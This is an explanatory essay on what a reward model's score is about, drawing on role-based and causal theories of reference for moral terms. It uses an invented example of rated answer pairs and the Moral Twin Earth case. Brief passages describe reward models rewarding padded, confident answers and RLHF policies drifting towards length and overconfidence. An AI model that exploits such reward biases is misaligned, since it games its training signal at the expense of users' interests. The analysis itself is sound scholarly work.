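# Which property a trained system's value signal tracks when several properties fit the same functional role

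## The question and the terms it needs

Metasemantics is the part of the philosophy of language that studies what makes a word, a concept or a signal mean what it does. Philosophers have often asked this about moral words, such as what makes "good" a word for one property rather than another. A similar question arises for artificial systems that learn from ratings, including chatbots. They learn from a quantity that ranks options, guides choice and changes under correction, which is roughly the role "good" plays in human life. A value signal is any quantity that ranks options for a trained system. Several properties may fit the signal's role equally well, and then it is unclear which of them, if any, the signal tracks.

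### A thousand rated answers

In an invented example, a company collects 1,000 questions from users and generates two answers to each. A rater reads every pair and marks one answer as better. Engineers then use the marks to train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. The score should be higher for the marked answer than for the other one.

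Three properties compete to be what the score is about. "Judged better by the rater" matches all 1,000 marks by definition, since the marks simply record the rater's judgements. "More helpful" matches 970. "Longer and more confident" matches 960. Suppose that the exceptions do not overlap, so that the pairs divide like this:

| Number of pairs | Is the marked answer the more helpful one? | Is it the longer and more confident one? |
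|---|---|---|
| 930 | yes | yes |
| 40 | yes | no |
| 30 | no | yes |

In the 40 pairs, the rater correctly judged a short, plain answer to be better than a wordy one. In the 30 pairs, the rater mistakenly preferred a fluent answer that contained an error. The case is invented but plausible. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reviews research reporting that reward models often give longer answers higher scores even when they are no more helpful.

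Engineers commonly check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which the marked answer gets the higher score. Suppose the trained model scores the marked answer higher in 950 of 1,000 pairs. A network that measured helpfulness with a little noise could do this, and so could one that measured length and confidence with slightly less noise. Accuracy does not show which pairs the model got right, and only 70 of the 1,000 pairs distinguish those two properties. If the more helpful answer scored higher in all 70, that would be good evidence that the model does not measure length and confidence. It would not rule out other properties that go with helpfulness in all 1,000 pairs, such as being what an expert would have preferred.

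Perfect accuracy would not settle the matter either. It would fit a network that tracks "judged better by the rater", but it would equally fit one that measures helpfulness and has memorised 30 exceptions. The first candidate is also suspect because it matches the labels by definition, as it would for any set of human labels. By the same reasoning, a network trained on photographs that people labelled "dog" would be about being labelled "dog", never about dogs. A child whose father sometimes called a coyote a dog would mean by "dog" whatever her father calls one, which few people would accept. The rater's judgement could still be the right answer, and it is a much more natural candidate for a reward model than the father's is for the child. But the best match with the labels cannot, as a general rule, decide what a signal is about.

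### Rewards, values and policies

The score is part of a larger procedure, which can be described in terms from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. The system acts in a situation and receives a number, called the reward signal, and training then makes the actions that brought high numbers more likely. The rule that assigns the number is the reward function. In chess, it might give 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The policy is the system's way of behaving, which in chess is the probability of each possible move in each position. A value function is a learned estimate of the total reward to expect from a position onwards. Capturing a queen brings no reward under this chess rule, but the resulting position usually has a high value because it tends to lead to a win.

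Nobody can write down such a rule for good answers to open questions, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned rule instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the reward model plays the role of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that engineers fit it to human preferences. The handbook's full text, the RLHF Book, divides the procedure into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The language model is the policy, each score is a reward signal, and the reward function is whatever rule the reward model has learned to compute.

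Training the reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimizes −log σ(r_marked − r_other), averaged over all pairs. If the marked answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss for that pair is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1 because, as Lambert points out, only differences count. The marks therefore give no meaning to a score of zero. They provide evidence about which of two answers to the same question is better, but not about whether either is good. The candidate properties are therefore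 comparative: *more* helpful, *longer* and *more* confident, and judged *better*.

The last step often also uses a value function, which estimates partway through an answer how much reward the answer will have received by the end. The value function could be tracking what the reward model will award, a candidate that doesn't apply to the reward model itself. So a claim about "the system's values" may concern the reward model's score, the value function's estimate or some quantity inside the policy, and an answer for one of these may not apply to the others. Lambert notes that papers on RLHF use "value" both for an estimate of future reward and for a moral principle, without always distinguishing the two. In "value function", the word has only the first sense.

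Practitioners describe the target in two ways. Lambert says the standard reward model predicts the probability that a piece of text is the preferred one, which suggests that the target is the rater's judgement. Lambert also describes human ratings as an indirect metric for the reward designers want, which suggests that the target is something like helpfulness. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither explains what would make it the right one.

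### Words, concepts, properties and extensions

A word belongs to a language. The English word "helpful" and the German word "hilfreich" express the same concept. A concept is a way of thinking of something, and it forms part of beliefs and wishes. A property is a feature that things themselves have. The extension of a word, concept or property is the collection of things it applies to.

Two concepts can pick out one property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* discusses Sam, who believes that he has drawn a triangle but does not believe that he has drawn a closed three-sided shape. Sam has two concepts, but philosophers disagree about whether there are also two properties. The philosopher David Lewis defended a criterion on which properties are identical if exactly the same things, actual and possible, have them. On that criterion, Sam is thinking of one property in two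 ways. Some philosophers distinguish properties more finely. Others keep properties coarse-grained and explain the difference in Sam's mind by his concepts, which is the more convenient usage for questions about reward. In the rated pairs, where the rater had to mark exactly one of the two answers as better, "marked as better" and "not passed over" express two concepts of a single property.

Two properties can also share an extension by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world in which every sphere has a mass of one gram and nothing else does. Being a sphere and having that mass are still different properties, because a heavier sphere is possible. If the company had happened to collect only the 930 pairs in which helpfulness and confident length pick out the same answer, those two properties would have had the same extension in training, and counting matches could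 not have told them apart. They would still have been different properties, because a short, hesitant answer can be the more helpful one.

As a rough test, two descriptions of a signal name distinct candidate properties if they would differ on some possible pair of answers, even if no such pair appeared in training. If they would agree on every possible pair, they probably express two concepts of one property, and it is pointless to argue over which of them the signal is "really" about.

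### Four senses of "track"

People who say that a signal tracks a property may mean any of four things. They may mean that the two are correlated, so that over some range of cases the signal is higher where there is more of the property. They may mean that the property causally regulates the signal, so that changing the property while holding the rest fixed would change the signal. (Richard Boyd's theory of moral reference uses a relation of this kind, which operates over the history of a word's use.) They may mean that the signal is about the property, so that the signal is accurate or mistaken by the standard of that property. Or they may mean that the signal steers behaviour towards the property, so that a system acting on the signal brings about more of it.

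A smoke alarm in a small kitchen shows how the four can differ. Its noise correlates with breakfast, because most of the smoke in that kitchen comes from toast. The density of particles in its sensing chamber regulates the noise, so a puff of dust will set it off without any toast or fire. The noise is about fire, or at least people treat it that way when they call the toast episodes false alarms. It steers the household towards eating cereal instead of toast.

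A property can likewise correlate with the reward model's score without regulating it. Suppose the network computes its score from the number of words and the absence of phrases such as "I may be wrong". The score correlates with all three candidates over the 1,000 pairs. Length and confidence regulate it directly. Adding a hundred words of padding will raise the score, while correcting a false statement without altering length or tone will not change it. The rater's judgements also regulate the score indirectly, since they shaped the network during training.

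Knowing all of this doesn't settle what the score is *about*. If padded nonsense gets a high score, engineers who built the score to measure helpfulness will call this an error. Someone who thinks the score is about whatever currently causes it will say it correctly measured length and confidence.

Steering also depends on the starting model and the training rule. Training usually maximizes the policy's expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under that rule gives each answer its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, scoring one point higher than another answer raises an answer's probability relative to the other by a factor of about 2.7. This training could lengthen answers well past the point where the rater would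 still mark them as better, and the score would then steer the policy away from both helpfulness and approval.

An experiment with a length penalty shows that steering and aboutness can separate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against one fixed reward model and subtracted from each score a penalty proportional to the answer's length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model got fewer questions right on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz, while its results on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting level. The total reward differed between the two conditions, but the reward model was the same network in both, so what its score was about presumably stayed the same even though training produced different behaviour. The experiment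 used only one language model and one reward model, with four random seeds for each penalty setting, so it doesn't show how often steering and aboutness separate.

### Roles and references

A functional role is the pattern of causes and effects that a thing has within a system. Some things are defined by their functional role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice, whatever it is made of. A deliberately simple version of the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, and wincing or moaning. Either nerves or silicon could fill this role.

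The reward model's score has a functional role too. Answers cause it, it causes changes in the policy, and new ratings can correct it. The engineers know that a particular output of a particular network fills this role. The open question is which property that output is about.

On a role-based theory, a word or signal gets its meaning from its role in inference, judgement and action, and that role must determine which property it is about. On a referential theory, its meaning is the property it refers to, and it refers to that property because of causal or historical links between them.

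The role-based idea is most persuasive for the word "and". Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, suggests that one could specify its meaning by the special status of a few inferences: from "p" and "q" to "p and q", and from "p and q" back to "p". This works even if nothing in the world corresponds to "and". Gilbert Harman, in a passage reprinted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, counts practical reasoning that leads to action as part of a concept's role, which lets the idea cover "good" and "ought". Ralph Wedgwood and Frank Jackson have developed role-based theories of such words. The simplest case for the referential idea is a thought about a dog. On the causal theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010), thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them.

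Each approach has a difficulty that bears directly on the thousand pairs. For the role approach, the difficulty is that a role may fit too many properties. Block recounts Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and behaves like water, is made of a different chemical, XYZ. The word "water" has the same role inside the heads of people on both planets, yet it arguably refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Some role theorists answer by adding a second, referential factor to meaning, and Harman answers by including relations to things in the world in a word's role, so the two approaches differ less sharply than their definitions suggest.

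Causal links may connect a symbol to too many things. If dogs and blows to the head both cause a certain mental symbol, a causal theory has to include an explanation of why the symbol is about dogs alone. The score similarly has many causes, including helpful content, length, a confident tone and the rater's taste.

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen says that a moral realist should demand a metasemantics for moral language that predicts which properties moral terms will refer to in various possible scenarios. A theory of the reward model's score should likewise determine which property, if any, the score is about. Suppose the trained model gives the less helpful answer the higher score in each of the 30 pairs where the rater marked that answer. The score is then wrong all 30 times if it is about helpfulness, but right every time if it is about the rater's judgement, or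 about length and confidence. A theory might also imply that nothing settles the matter and that the score is about no one of these properties in particular, but it would have to justify that verdict too.

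## Functional-role theories of normative terms

Philosophers call the role-based approach to meaning conceptual role semantics. It suits words such as "good", "wrong" and "ought" because much of what sets them apart is what people do after using them. Someone who hears that an action is unpleasant can sensibly reply "So what?", but that reply makes little sense from someone who has just agreed that the action is wrong. Sinclair's *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* (2017) argues that a role theory can explain this contrast, since it can make a link to motivation part of what it takes to grasp "wrong". A role theory could also explain why nobody has managed to define "wrong" in wholly non-moral words, because a list of non-moral conditions leaves out that link.

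Chrisman, in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, points out that a role theorist and an opponent can agree that "is red" applies to exactly the red things but disagree about why. The opponent holds that it applies to them because it stands for redness, while the role theorist holds that it does so because of its connections with "is coloured", "is crimson" and "is orange". A role theorist who also wants to know which property a word is about needs a further principle linking roles to properties.

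Christopher Peacocke, whose work on concepts many of these theories build on, proposed that a concept refers to the property that makes the beliefs its role produces true and ensures that the inferences its role includes never lead from truth to falsehood. Sinclair illustrates this with a concept F that has two rules: believe that a thing is F when it is green, and infer from "it is F" that it is coloured. The property of being green meets both requirements, but so do "green or blue" and "coloured" itself. To exclude these, one must add that the belief is true *only* when the thing is green. It also matters that the first rule starts from green things in the world, because the inference to "coloured" would be just as good if F meant red.

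### Wedgwood's two stages

Ralph Wedgwood applied this approach to moral terms in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001). He claims that a moral term's role in practical reasoning is enough both to distinguish its meaning from that of other terms and to determine which property or relation, if any, it stands for. His main example is the concept of one option being, all things considered, a better thing for me to do now than another.

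The first stage gives the concept's meaning, which according to Wedgwood is defined by one basic rule. Accepting that x is better than y commits a person to a conditional intention to do x rather than y if she does either. One state commits a person to another if, whenever the first is rational for her, the second is too, at least once the question comes up. Suppose Mara judges that walking to work would be better than driving. If her judgement is rational, then so is an intention to walk if she either walks or drives. She may still stay at home, because the rule only compares the two options. To possess the concept, a person must be disposed to follow the rule, and this disposition must not depend on a separate justification for following it.

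The second stage determines what the term refers to. Wedgwood calls a role valid if the correctness of the starting state guarantees that the resulting state is uniquely correct. He calls it complete if the resulting state is correct only when the starting state is. The term refers to whatever makes its role both valid and complete. In Mara's case, this is the relation that holds between walking and driving exactly when it is correct for her to prefer walking and a mistake to prefer driving. Wedgwood identifies this relation as being a better thing to do.

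The model for this step is logic. The inferences that define "and" are guaranteed never to lead from truth to falsehood only if "p and q" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. This requirement settles the whole truth table for "and" without anyone having to find something in the world called conjunction. Wedgwood's later book *The Nature of Normativity* (2007) treats "ought" in the same way. McPherson summarizes its rule in *Unnatural Normativity?*: to believe that I ought to bring something about at a certain time is to be rationally committed to making it part of my ideal plan for that time.

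The second stage depends on the word "correct". A theory that uses the correctness of preferences to identify the property "better" stands for can choose between rival candidates only if something else settles which preferences are correct. In *Uggles and Muggles*, Lenman (2010) complains that Wedgwood says very little about normative properties beyond their importance to rational people. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to know whether "better" stands for pleasure, satisfied preference or something else, though it may not trouble someone who only wants to know what *kind* of thing it stands for.

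In *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, Laura and François Schroeter (2003) raise a deeper objection. They argue that following Wedgwood's rule gives no reason to think that a person's word stands for a normative property at all. If a man called Theo tosses a coin whenever he faces two options, calls the winning option "better" and always forms the matching intention, he follows the rule as reliably as anyone. By Wedgwood's account, his word refers to the relation of being a better thing to do, although nothing in his use of it is sensitive to whether one thing is better than another. It would be more natural to conclude that his word refers to nothing. Wedgwood could require more of a competent speaker, such as some grasp of what makes a preference correct, but the Schroeters reply that the account would then presuppose the understanding of normative notions that it was supposed to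 explain.

Wedgwood's answer, as Sinclair reconstructs it, is that independent arguments establish that moral concepts refer to real properties, so the rule only has to determine which ones. Sinclair rejects this answer. If only rules inside the head fix reference, he argues, nothing justifies taking "better" to refer to a property in the world. If links to the world also help fix reference, the rule is not the whole account of the concept, contrary to Wedgwood's claim. And if something other than what it takes to possess the concept fixes reference, two concepts could have the same rule while only one of them referred to anything, which Sinclair finds implausible.

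That last point is weaker than it looks. A general principle assigning the same property to every concept with the same rule would rule out such a pair of concepts. But Wedgwood would still need a reason to believe the principle, and the example of "and" is not one. As Sinclair notes, the truth table for "and" can describe how people use the word without any claim that it refers to something.

If the principle holds anyway, it has a consequence that Lenman illustrates with the Uggles, intelligent creatures on the planet Ug whose ruling passion is to torment a simpler species, the Huggles. The Uggles say things like "You ought to bash that Huggle harder", and they plan accordingly. Lenman would like to say that they share our concept of "ought" and apply it wrongly, because that makes the best sense of our disagreement with them. He thinks Wedgwood cannot say this, because Wedgwood ties having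 a concept to rational dispositions that respond to real normative facts, and the Uggles respond to cruelty instead.

Wedgwood has more room to respond here than Lenman allows. The rule for "ought" covers the step from a judgement to a plan, and the Uggles take that step as reliably as humans do. Their "ought" could then refer to what ours refers to, and they would be mistaken nearly every time they used it. (The philosopher Matti Eklund has pressed the challenge that one normative role could instead go with two different properties.) But this response makes reference almost entirely independent of the pattern of use. McPherson illustrates the same problem with a logical term. Aphrodite has the rational disposition for using "or", but other dispositions always override it, so in practice she uses "or" roughly as other people use "and". Wedgwood's account implies that she still has the concept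 "or", which McPherson finds hard to believe.

### Defining terms by the theory that contains them

A different method defines a group of terms by everything people accept about them, instead of by one rule. Frank Ramsey suggested in the 1920s that a scientific theory could be restated by replacing its new terms with variables. David Lewis turned this into a method of definition in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He later compared it to a detective's account of a crime. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder a man and describes what each did. His listeners have never heard these names, but they learn from the story that X is whoever did what it attributes to X.

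Frank Jackson, partly with Philip Pettit, applied the method to ethics and called the result moral functionalism. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he begins with folk morality, the network of moral opinions that people take for granted, and finds three kinds of clause in it. The first kind goes from nonmoral descriptions to moral verdicts, for example that intentional killing is normally wrong. The second connects moral terms with one another, for example that one person's right imposes duties on others. The third goes from moral judgements to motivation, for example that someone who judges an act to be right normally has at least some desire to do it. On this view, rightness is the property that occupies the place of "right" in the whole network.

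Because people disagree about morality and change their minds, Jackson uses mature folk morality, which is what folk morality would become after people had debated it as far as they could. He also argues that the property that fills the role must be descriptive. Two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some way that non-moral language could describe, so some description, perhaps an enormously long one, applies in every possible case to just the acts that are right. On Lewis's coarse criterion for when properties are identical, rightness is the property that this description picks out.

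A theory with only two moral terms is enough to show how the method works and where it can fail. It has three clauses:

1. People are moved to promote what they take to be good.
2. People are moved to avoid what they take to be bad.
3. Nothing could be both good and bad.

Call the theory T(good, bad). Replacing the two moral terms with variables gives the Ramsey sentence, ∃x ∃y T(x, y). It is true if there is at least one pair of properties such that people are moved to promote what they take to have x and to avoid what they take to have y, and nothing could have both. Lewis's definition adds that there is only one such pair:

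good = the x such that, for some y, ⟨x, y⟩ is the only pair that satisfies T.

Members of another hypothetical community are moved to bring about events that, on balance, are pleasant for the person affected or satisfy that person's preferences. They are moved to avoid events that, on balance, are painful for that person or frustrate their preferences. Five possible assignments fare as follows.

| "Good" stands for | "Bad" stands for | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
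|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant | painful | true | true | true |
| satisfies preferences | frustrates preferences | true | true | true |
| pleasant | frustrates preferences | true | true | false |
| satisfies preferences | painful | true | true | false |
| painful | pleasant | false | false | true |

The third clause removes the mixed pairs, since a surprise party can be pleasant for someone who wanted no party, and a marathon can be painful for a runner who wanted to finish it. The motivational clauses remove the reversed pair in the last row. Two assignments are left. The surprise party is good if "good" stands for pleasant, and bad if "good" stands for satisfying preferences.

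### Permutations and ties

The reversed pair is harmless here only because the first two clauses mention something non-moral, what people are moved to do. A different theory might say that the good is what it is right to promote and the bad is what it is wrong to promote, that nothing is both good and bad, and that nothing is both right and wrong. All four moral terms are then variables. If some assignment of properties makes this theory true, the theory stays true when "good" is swapped with "bad" and "right" with "wrong" at the same time. Because the clauses relate the terms only to one another, and do so symmetrically, they cannot determine which properties are good and right and which are bad and wrong.

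Michael Smith used colours to introduce the permutation problem in *The Moral Problem* (1994). People accept that red things look red to normal observers in good light and that orange is more like red than like green, and they accept similar claims about orange and yellow. Smith argued that once variables replace every colour word, too little remains to distinguish the role of red from that of another colour. He suspected that definitions of normative terms might fail in the same way, and in his own account of moral rightness he did not try to eliminate all normative vocabulary. Jackson's network has some protection because its clauses about killing and desire tie moral terms to things that can be described without moral terms. The amount of protection depends on how many such clauses survive the debate that leads to mature folk morality.

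Clauses about motivation do not decide between pleasure and satisfied preference. Each property and its opposite have the right links to motivation, and neither pair is a rearrangement of the other. In 1970 Lewis held that a theory's terms refer to nothing when more than one set of properties satisfies it, because the theory implies that only one set does. In later work he allowed that the terms may refer indeterminately in some such cases. "The surprise party was good" would then be true on one acceptable assignment and false on the other, and nothing would make either assignment the correct one. Lewis also allowed terms to refer when a theory is slightly wrong, provided that one set of properties comes close enough to satisfying it and no other set comes as close.

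Another clause in the role of "bad" could decide between being painful and frustrating preferences. If the community also accepts that deception is bad for a person who never finds out about it, being painful no longer fits the role, while frustrating preferences still does, at least for people who want to know the truth. Jackson hopes that mature folk morality will contain enough such clauses to leave one property for each role. He accepts that debate might end in different places for different communities, and that "right" would then mean different things in those communities. If both properties satisfy every clause, the role can't decide between them, but Lewis could also appeal to reference magnets, which are properties that are easier to refer to than their rivals.

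### Roles without a property behind them

Wedgwood and Jackson use different kinds of role to find a property. Sinclair sorts role theories into eight kinds using three distinctions. A narrow role consists only of connections among a person's mental states, while a wide role also includes connections between those states and things outside the head. The connections may be normative, so that one state makes another rational, or non-normative, so that one state tends to cause another. A role may also be purely doxastic, linking a judgement only to beliefs, or conative, linking it to desires, intentions or other motivating states as well. Wedgwood's roles are narrow, normative and conative. Sinclair classes Jackson's as wide, non-normative and conative, and calls theories with wide, non-normative and purely doxastic roles "Cornell realism".

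Sinclair then eliminates six of the eight. Purely doxastic roles cannot explain why moral judgements motivate people. Wide roles, he argues, give the wrong result in the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, in which two communities use "right" in response to different properties and still seem to disagree about what is right. That leaves the two kinds of narrow, conative role. The Schroeters' objection convinces Sinclair that a narrow role cannot secure reference to a real property, so he concludes that role theories support expressivism.

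Expressivists explain normative judgements by their role in guiding action, and deny that they describe a normative part of reality. In *Conceptual Role Expressivism and Defective Concepts*, Brown identifies three commitments that make a role theory expressivist. The role of a normative concept must not start from normative facts, must include an essential link to desires, emotions or other practical attitudes, and must not give normative thoughts a content that represents normative facts in any substantial sense. Paul Horwich's proposal for the "ought" of practical rationality meets all three. It holds, roughly, that people believe they ought to do something if and only if they are strongly inclined to do it.

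Sinclair's own proposal, as Brown presents it, uses Wedgwood's rule for "better" unchanged. Sinclair and Wedgwood agree about which role defines the concept, but only Wedgwood goes on to find a property that makes the rule correct. Sinclair adopts a deflationary account of truth, on which "walking is better than driving" is true if and only if walking is better than driving, and nothing more needs explaining. On this view, speakers can still call judgements true or false, but no relation between "better" and a property explains the word's meaning, so we can explain that meaning without identifying a property that the word tracks.

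Functional roles may also help expressivists with an old difficulty. If "wrong" merely expressed disapproval, it would be hard to explain its meaning in "If lying is wrong, Tom will feel guilty", since a speaker can assert this without disapproving of lying. Chrisman describes how Simon Blackburn has used roles to address this. Roughly, a conditional means what it does because it leads a thinker from its first part to its second, and the role of "wrong" includes both inferences of this sort and intentions not to act. Chrisman adds that the theory still has to distinguish the connections that give a word its meaning from the many others that happen to exist in people's minds.

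Brown doubts that this alliance achieves much. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from "p", infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q", infer "q". Anyone who follows both can infer any statement from any other, so a set of rules does not always yield a usable concept. Brown asks expressivists to explain why normative concepts, as they describe them, are fit for complex thoughts and genuine inferences. He offers an answer, but thinks it leaves expressivism less distinctive than expressivists claim. Another doubt applies to every theory that makes motivation part of a word's meaning. A speaker who says "I ought to eat more iron" reveals a motive or commitment, but Väyrynen wonders whether this comes from the meaning of "ought" or only from what people usually convey by saying such things about themselves.

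### What the score's role would settle

For the thousand rated pairs, the Ramsey–Lewis method would begin with a small theory about x, the quality that the reward model's score is about. Suppose this theory has just three clauses: the marked answer usually has more x than the other one, training on the score favours answers with more x, and two answers cannot each have more x than the other. The rater's judgement, helpfulness, and length and confidence all fit the theory over these pairs, since each matches most of the marks. If "always" replaces "usually", only the rater's judgement fits. Adding instead a clause that the rater can be wrong about which answer has more x rules out the rater's judgement. A further clause, that padding never adds x, rules out length and confidence. Helpfulness still fits, as do rivals such as what an expert would have preferred.

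The result therefore depends on which clauses belong in the theory. For the word "good", they come from what speakers accept, but a reward model doesn't accept platitudes about its score, so anyone applying the method has to choose between two other sources. Clauses taken from the engineers' beliefs would define what the engineers mean by "the score". Clauses that describe the network's own causes and effects might give a different answer. For example, if x is whatever raises the network's output, and padding raises it, then "padding never adds x" is false. Using the network's own role also requires knowing what changes its output. If the value signal is hidden inside the policy, the internal state that plays the role would have to be found first.

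The permutation problem has a close counterpart in trained systems. If every score is multiplied by −1 and the training rule is reversed to favour low numbers, the two changes cancel out and the training target stays the same. The scores alone therefore cannot show which end of the scale means "better". The scale gets its direction from how the training procedure uses the scores, just as "good" and "bad" got theirs from the motivational clauses.

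Applying Wedgwood's theory requires a different kind of information, about which preferences are correct. His rule runs from a judgement to an intention and concerns what is rational. The score *causes* changes in the policy, but that does not commit anyone to an intention. So the theory applies only if the reward model and the policy together have states that can be rational or irrational, correct or mistaken. If they do, and if some signal in them follows the rule for "better", then that signal is about whichever relation makes it correct to prefer one answer to another. Suppose that relation is greater helpfulness. The score would then be mistaken whenever it favoured a less helpful answer. It would still be about helpfulness even if training had gone so badly that it rewarded only padding, and in that case it would resemble the Uggles' "ought". Counting marks could not confirm or refute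 this, because marks do not establish which preferences are correct.

An expressivist would compare the score with a preference. When engineers complain that the system favours padded answers, their preferences conflict with its training, and the score need not have misrepresented any property. But the comparison is imperfect. Brown reports a test by Sebastian Köhler on which representational states have sensory inputs but no direct link to action, and conative states have the reverse. The score depends closely on the text of an answer and also drives changes in behaviour, so it partly resembles both. An expressivist would also have to know whether the system can reason with its evaluations, for instance from "if this answer is better, the user will need less help". A reward model that outputs one number per answer has no equivalent of such a conditional, though a language model trained on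 its scores might.

Sinclair leaves out links to the world mainly because people who apply "right" on different grounds still seem to disagree. This reason has less force for a reward model than for a moral word. Two reward models trained on different raters' marks will give the same answer different scores, but they hardly seem to disagree about a common subject. A wide role for the score could therefore include whatever features of the answers raise it. To find these features, engineers would have to edit the answers one feature at a time and compare the scores.

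## Causal theories of reference and the Moral Twin Earth test

On a causal theory of reference, speakers can refer to a thing without being able to describe it correctly. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, illustrates this with the name "Thales". Someone gave the name to a particular man, and later speakers learned it from earlier ones, each intending to use it for the same man. Thales supposedly believed that everything is water. Even if historians are wrong about that and some other Greek believed it, the name still refers to the man who was originally given it.

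Putnam extends the idea to words for kinds of stuff with Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain XYZ instead of H2O. On a causal theory, "water" refers to a different liquid on each planet because people there have always used the word for that liquid. Chemists on each planet had to discover what the liquid is made of, because nobody could have learned this by reflecting on what "water" means.

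The causal theory of reference gave moral realists an answer to G. E. Moore. Moore had argued that goodness cannot be a natural property such as pleasure, because people can always sensibly ask whether a given pleasure is good. By the same reasoning, water could not be H2O, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O. If "good" works like "water", it may refer to a natural property that nobody could identify just by thinking about the word.

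### Boyd's theory of "good"

Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) proposes that a term refers to a property, roughly, if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. The property then "regulates" the use of the term. The mechanisms usually include ways of recognising clear cases, teaching that passes on roughly true beliefs, and deference to people who know more. The use of the term must also give speakers significant knowledge of that property and not of others.

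A community's beliefs can tend towards truth and still include serious mistakes. Boyd points out that Newtonians were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time. But some of a community's early beliefs must be close enough to the truth for later reasoning to improve on them. The seventeenth-century chemists who guessed that matter consists of tiny corpuscles were wrong about almost everything else, but that lucky guess still pointed chemistry in a fruitful direction.

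Boyd proposes that moral goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. Some of these needs are medical, and others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation, the goods tend to support one another, and arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education help keep them together. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or the arrangements that unite them. Health is a similar cluster. Medical research can discover which features belong to it, sometimes with surprising results, but there may be no answer to which of two patients is healthier. Boyd expects some moral questions to have no answer for the same reason.

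Boyd would look at the history of the hypothetical community whose "good" fits both pleasure and satisfied preference, and ask which of the two its members had been getting better at recognising.

He also treats motivation differently, taking the link between "good" and action to be a fact about human psychology rather than part of the word's meaning. He concedes that a non-human thinker might understand all the facts about human goods and be indifferent to them. Humans usually do care, because of sympathy. Imagining myself in someone else's position is how I find out that she is suffering, and it also makes me want to help.

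One objection, often attributed to Marx, is that moral words have served the powerful. In the sixteenth century, the well-being of kings and aristocrats surely regulated talk of the divine right of kings. Boyd accepts this account of the doctrine's origin but compares the doctrine to research on intelligence, much of which, he says, followed class interests instead of the facts. "Intelligence" in those papers still refers to a real feature of people, because that feature regulates the word's use in other contexts. The prejudice even depends on this, since telling people that some group lacks intelligence can excuse mistreating the group only if they already know intelligence as something real. Likewise, a king gains nothing by claiming a right unless talk of rights has often enough concerned the needs of ordinary people.

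This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that moral words have no connection with human well-being, but it is weaker support for the claim that well-being regulates them more than anything else does. Similarly, forgery depends on genuine banknotes, but its existence does not show what share of the notes is genuine. Boyd himself calls his claim about "good" a controversial and partly empirical hypothesis.

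### Two planets and one word

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons began publishing their objection to this theory in 1991. They took Boyd to hold that each moral term refers to the one natural property that regulates how humans use it, and they invented Moral Twin Earth to test that claim.

1. On Earth a consequentialist property, such as maximizing overall happiness, regulates the use of "good". On Moral Twin Earth a deontological property does so, such as passing Kant's test of being something one could will as a universal law.
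2. The word has the same normative role on both planets. People use it to assess actions and institutions, usually act on their verdicts, and give those verdicts special weight in deciding what to do.
3. If the causal theory is true, "good" refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. If it refers to different properties, an Earthling who calls an act "good" and a twin who calls it "not good" do not really disagree.
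5. But they do seem to disagree, and about morality, not about words.
6. So the causal theory is false of "good".

Suppose that killing one innocent person would save many lives and maximize happiness but fail Kant's test. The Earthling says it would be good, and the twin says it would not. On the causal theory, both statements are true, and once the speakers learn that their words refer to different properties, they should have nothing left to argue about. Most philosophers who discuss the case find this hard to accept.

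The impression that speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth disagree depends mostly on their moral terms playing the same role. *Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow 2024) describes another community that calls an action "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and "permissible" when it involves going to the gym. Anyone who met these people would conclude that they were talking about fitness, and the impression of a moral disagreement would disappear.

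The theories make these predictions about Moral Twin Earth:

| Theory | What fixes the reference of "good" | Same property on both planets? | Do "good" and "not good" contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory, as Horgan and Timmons read Boyd | The property that regulates its use | No | No |
| Role theory that uses only the normative role (Wedgwood) | Its part in guiding choice | Yes | Yes |
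| Role theory that uses the whole of folk morality (Jackson) | All the clauses that survive debate | Only if both moralities lead to one property | Only in that case |

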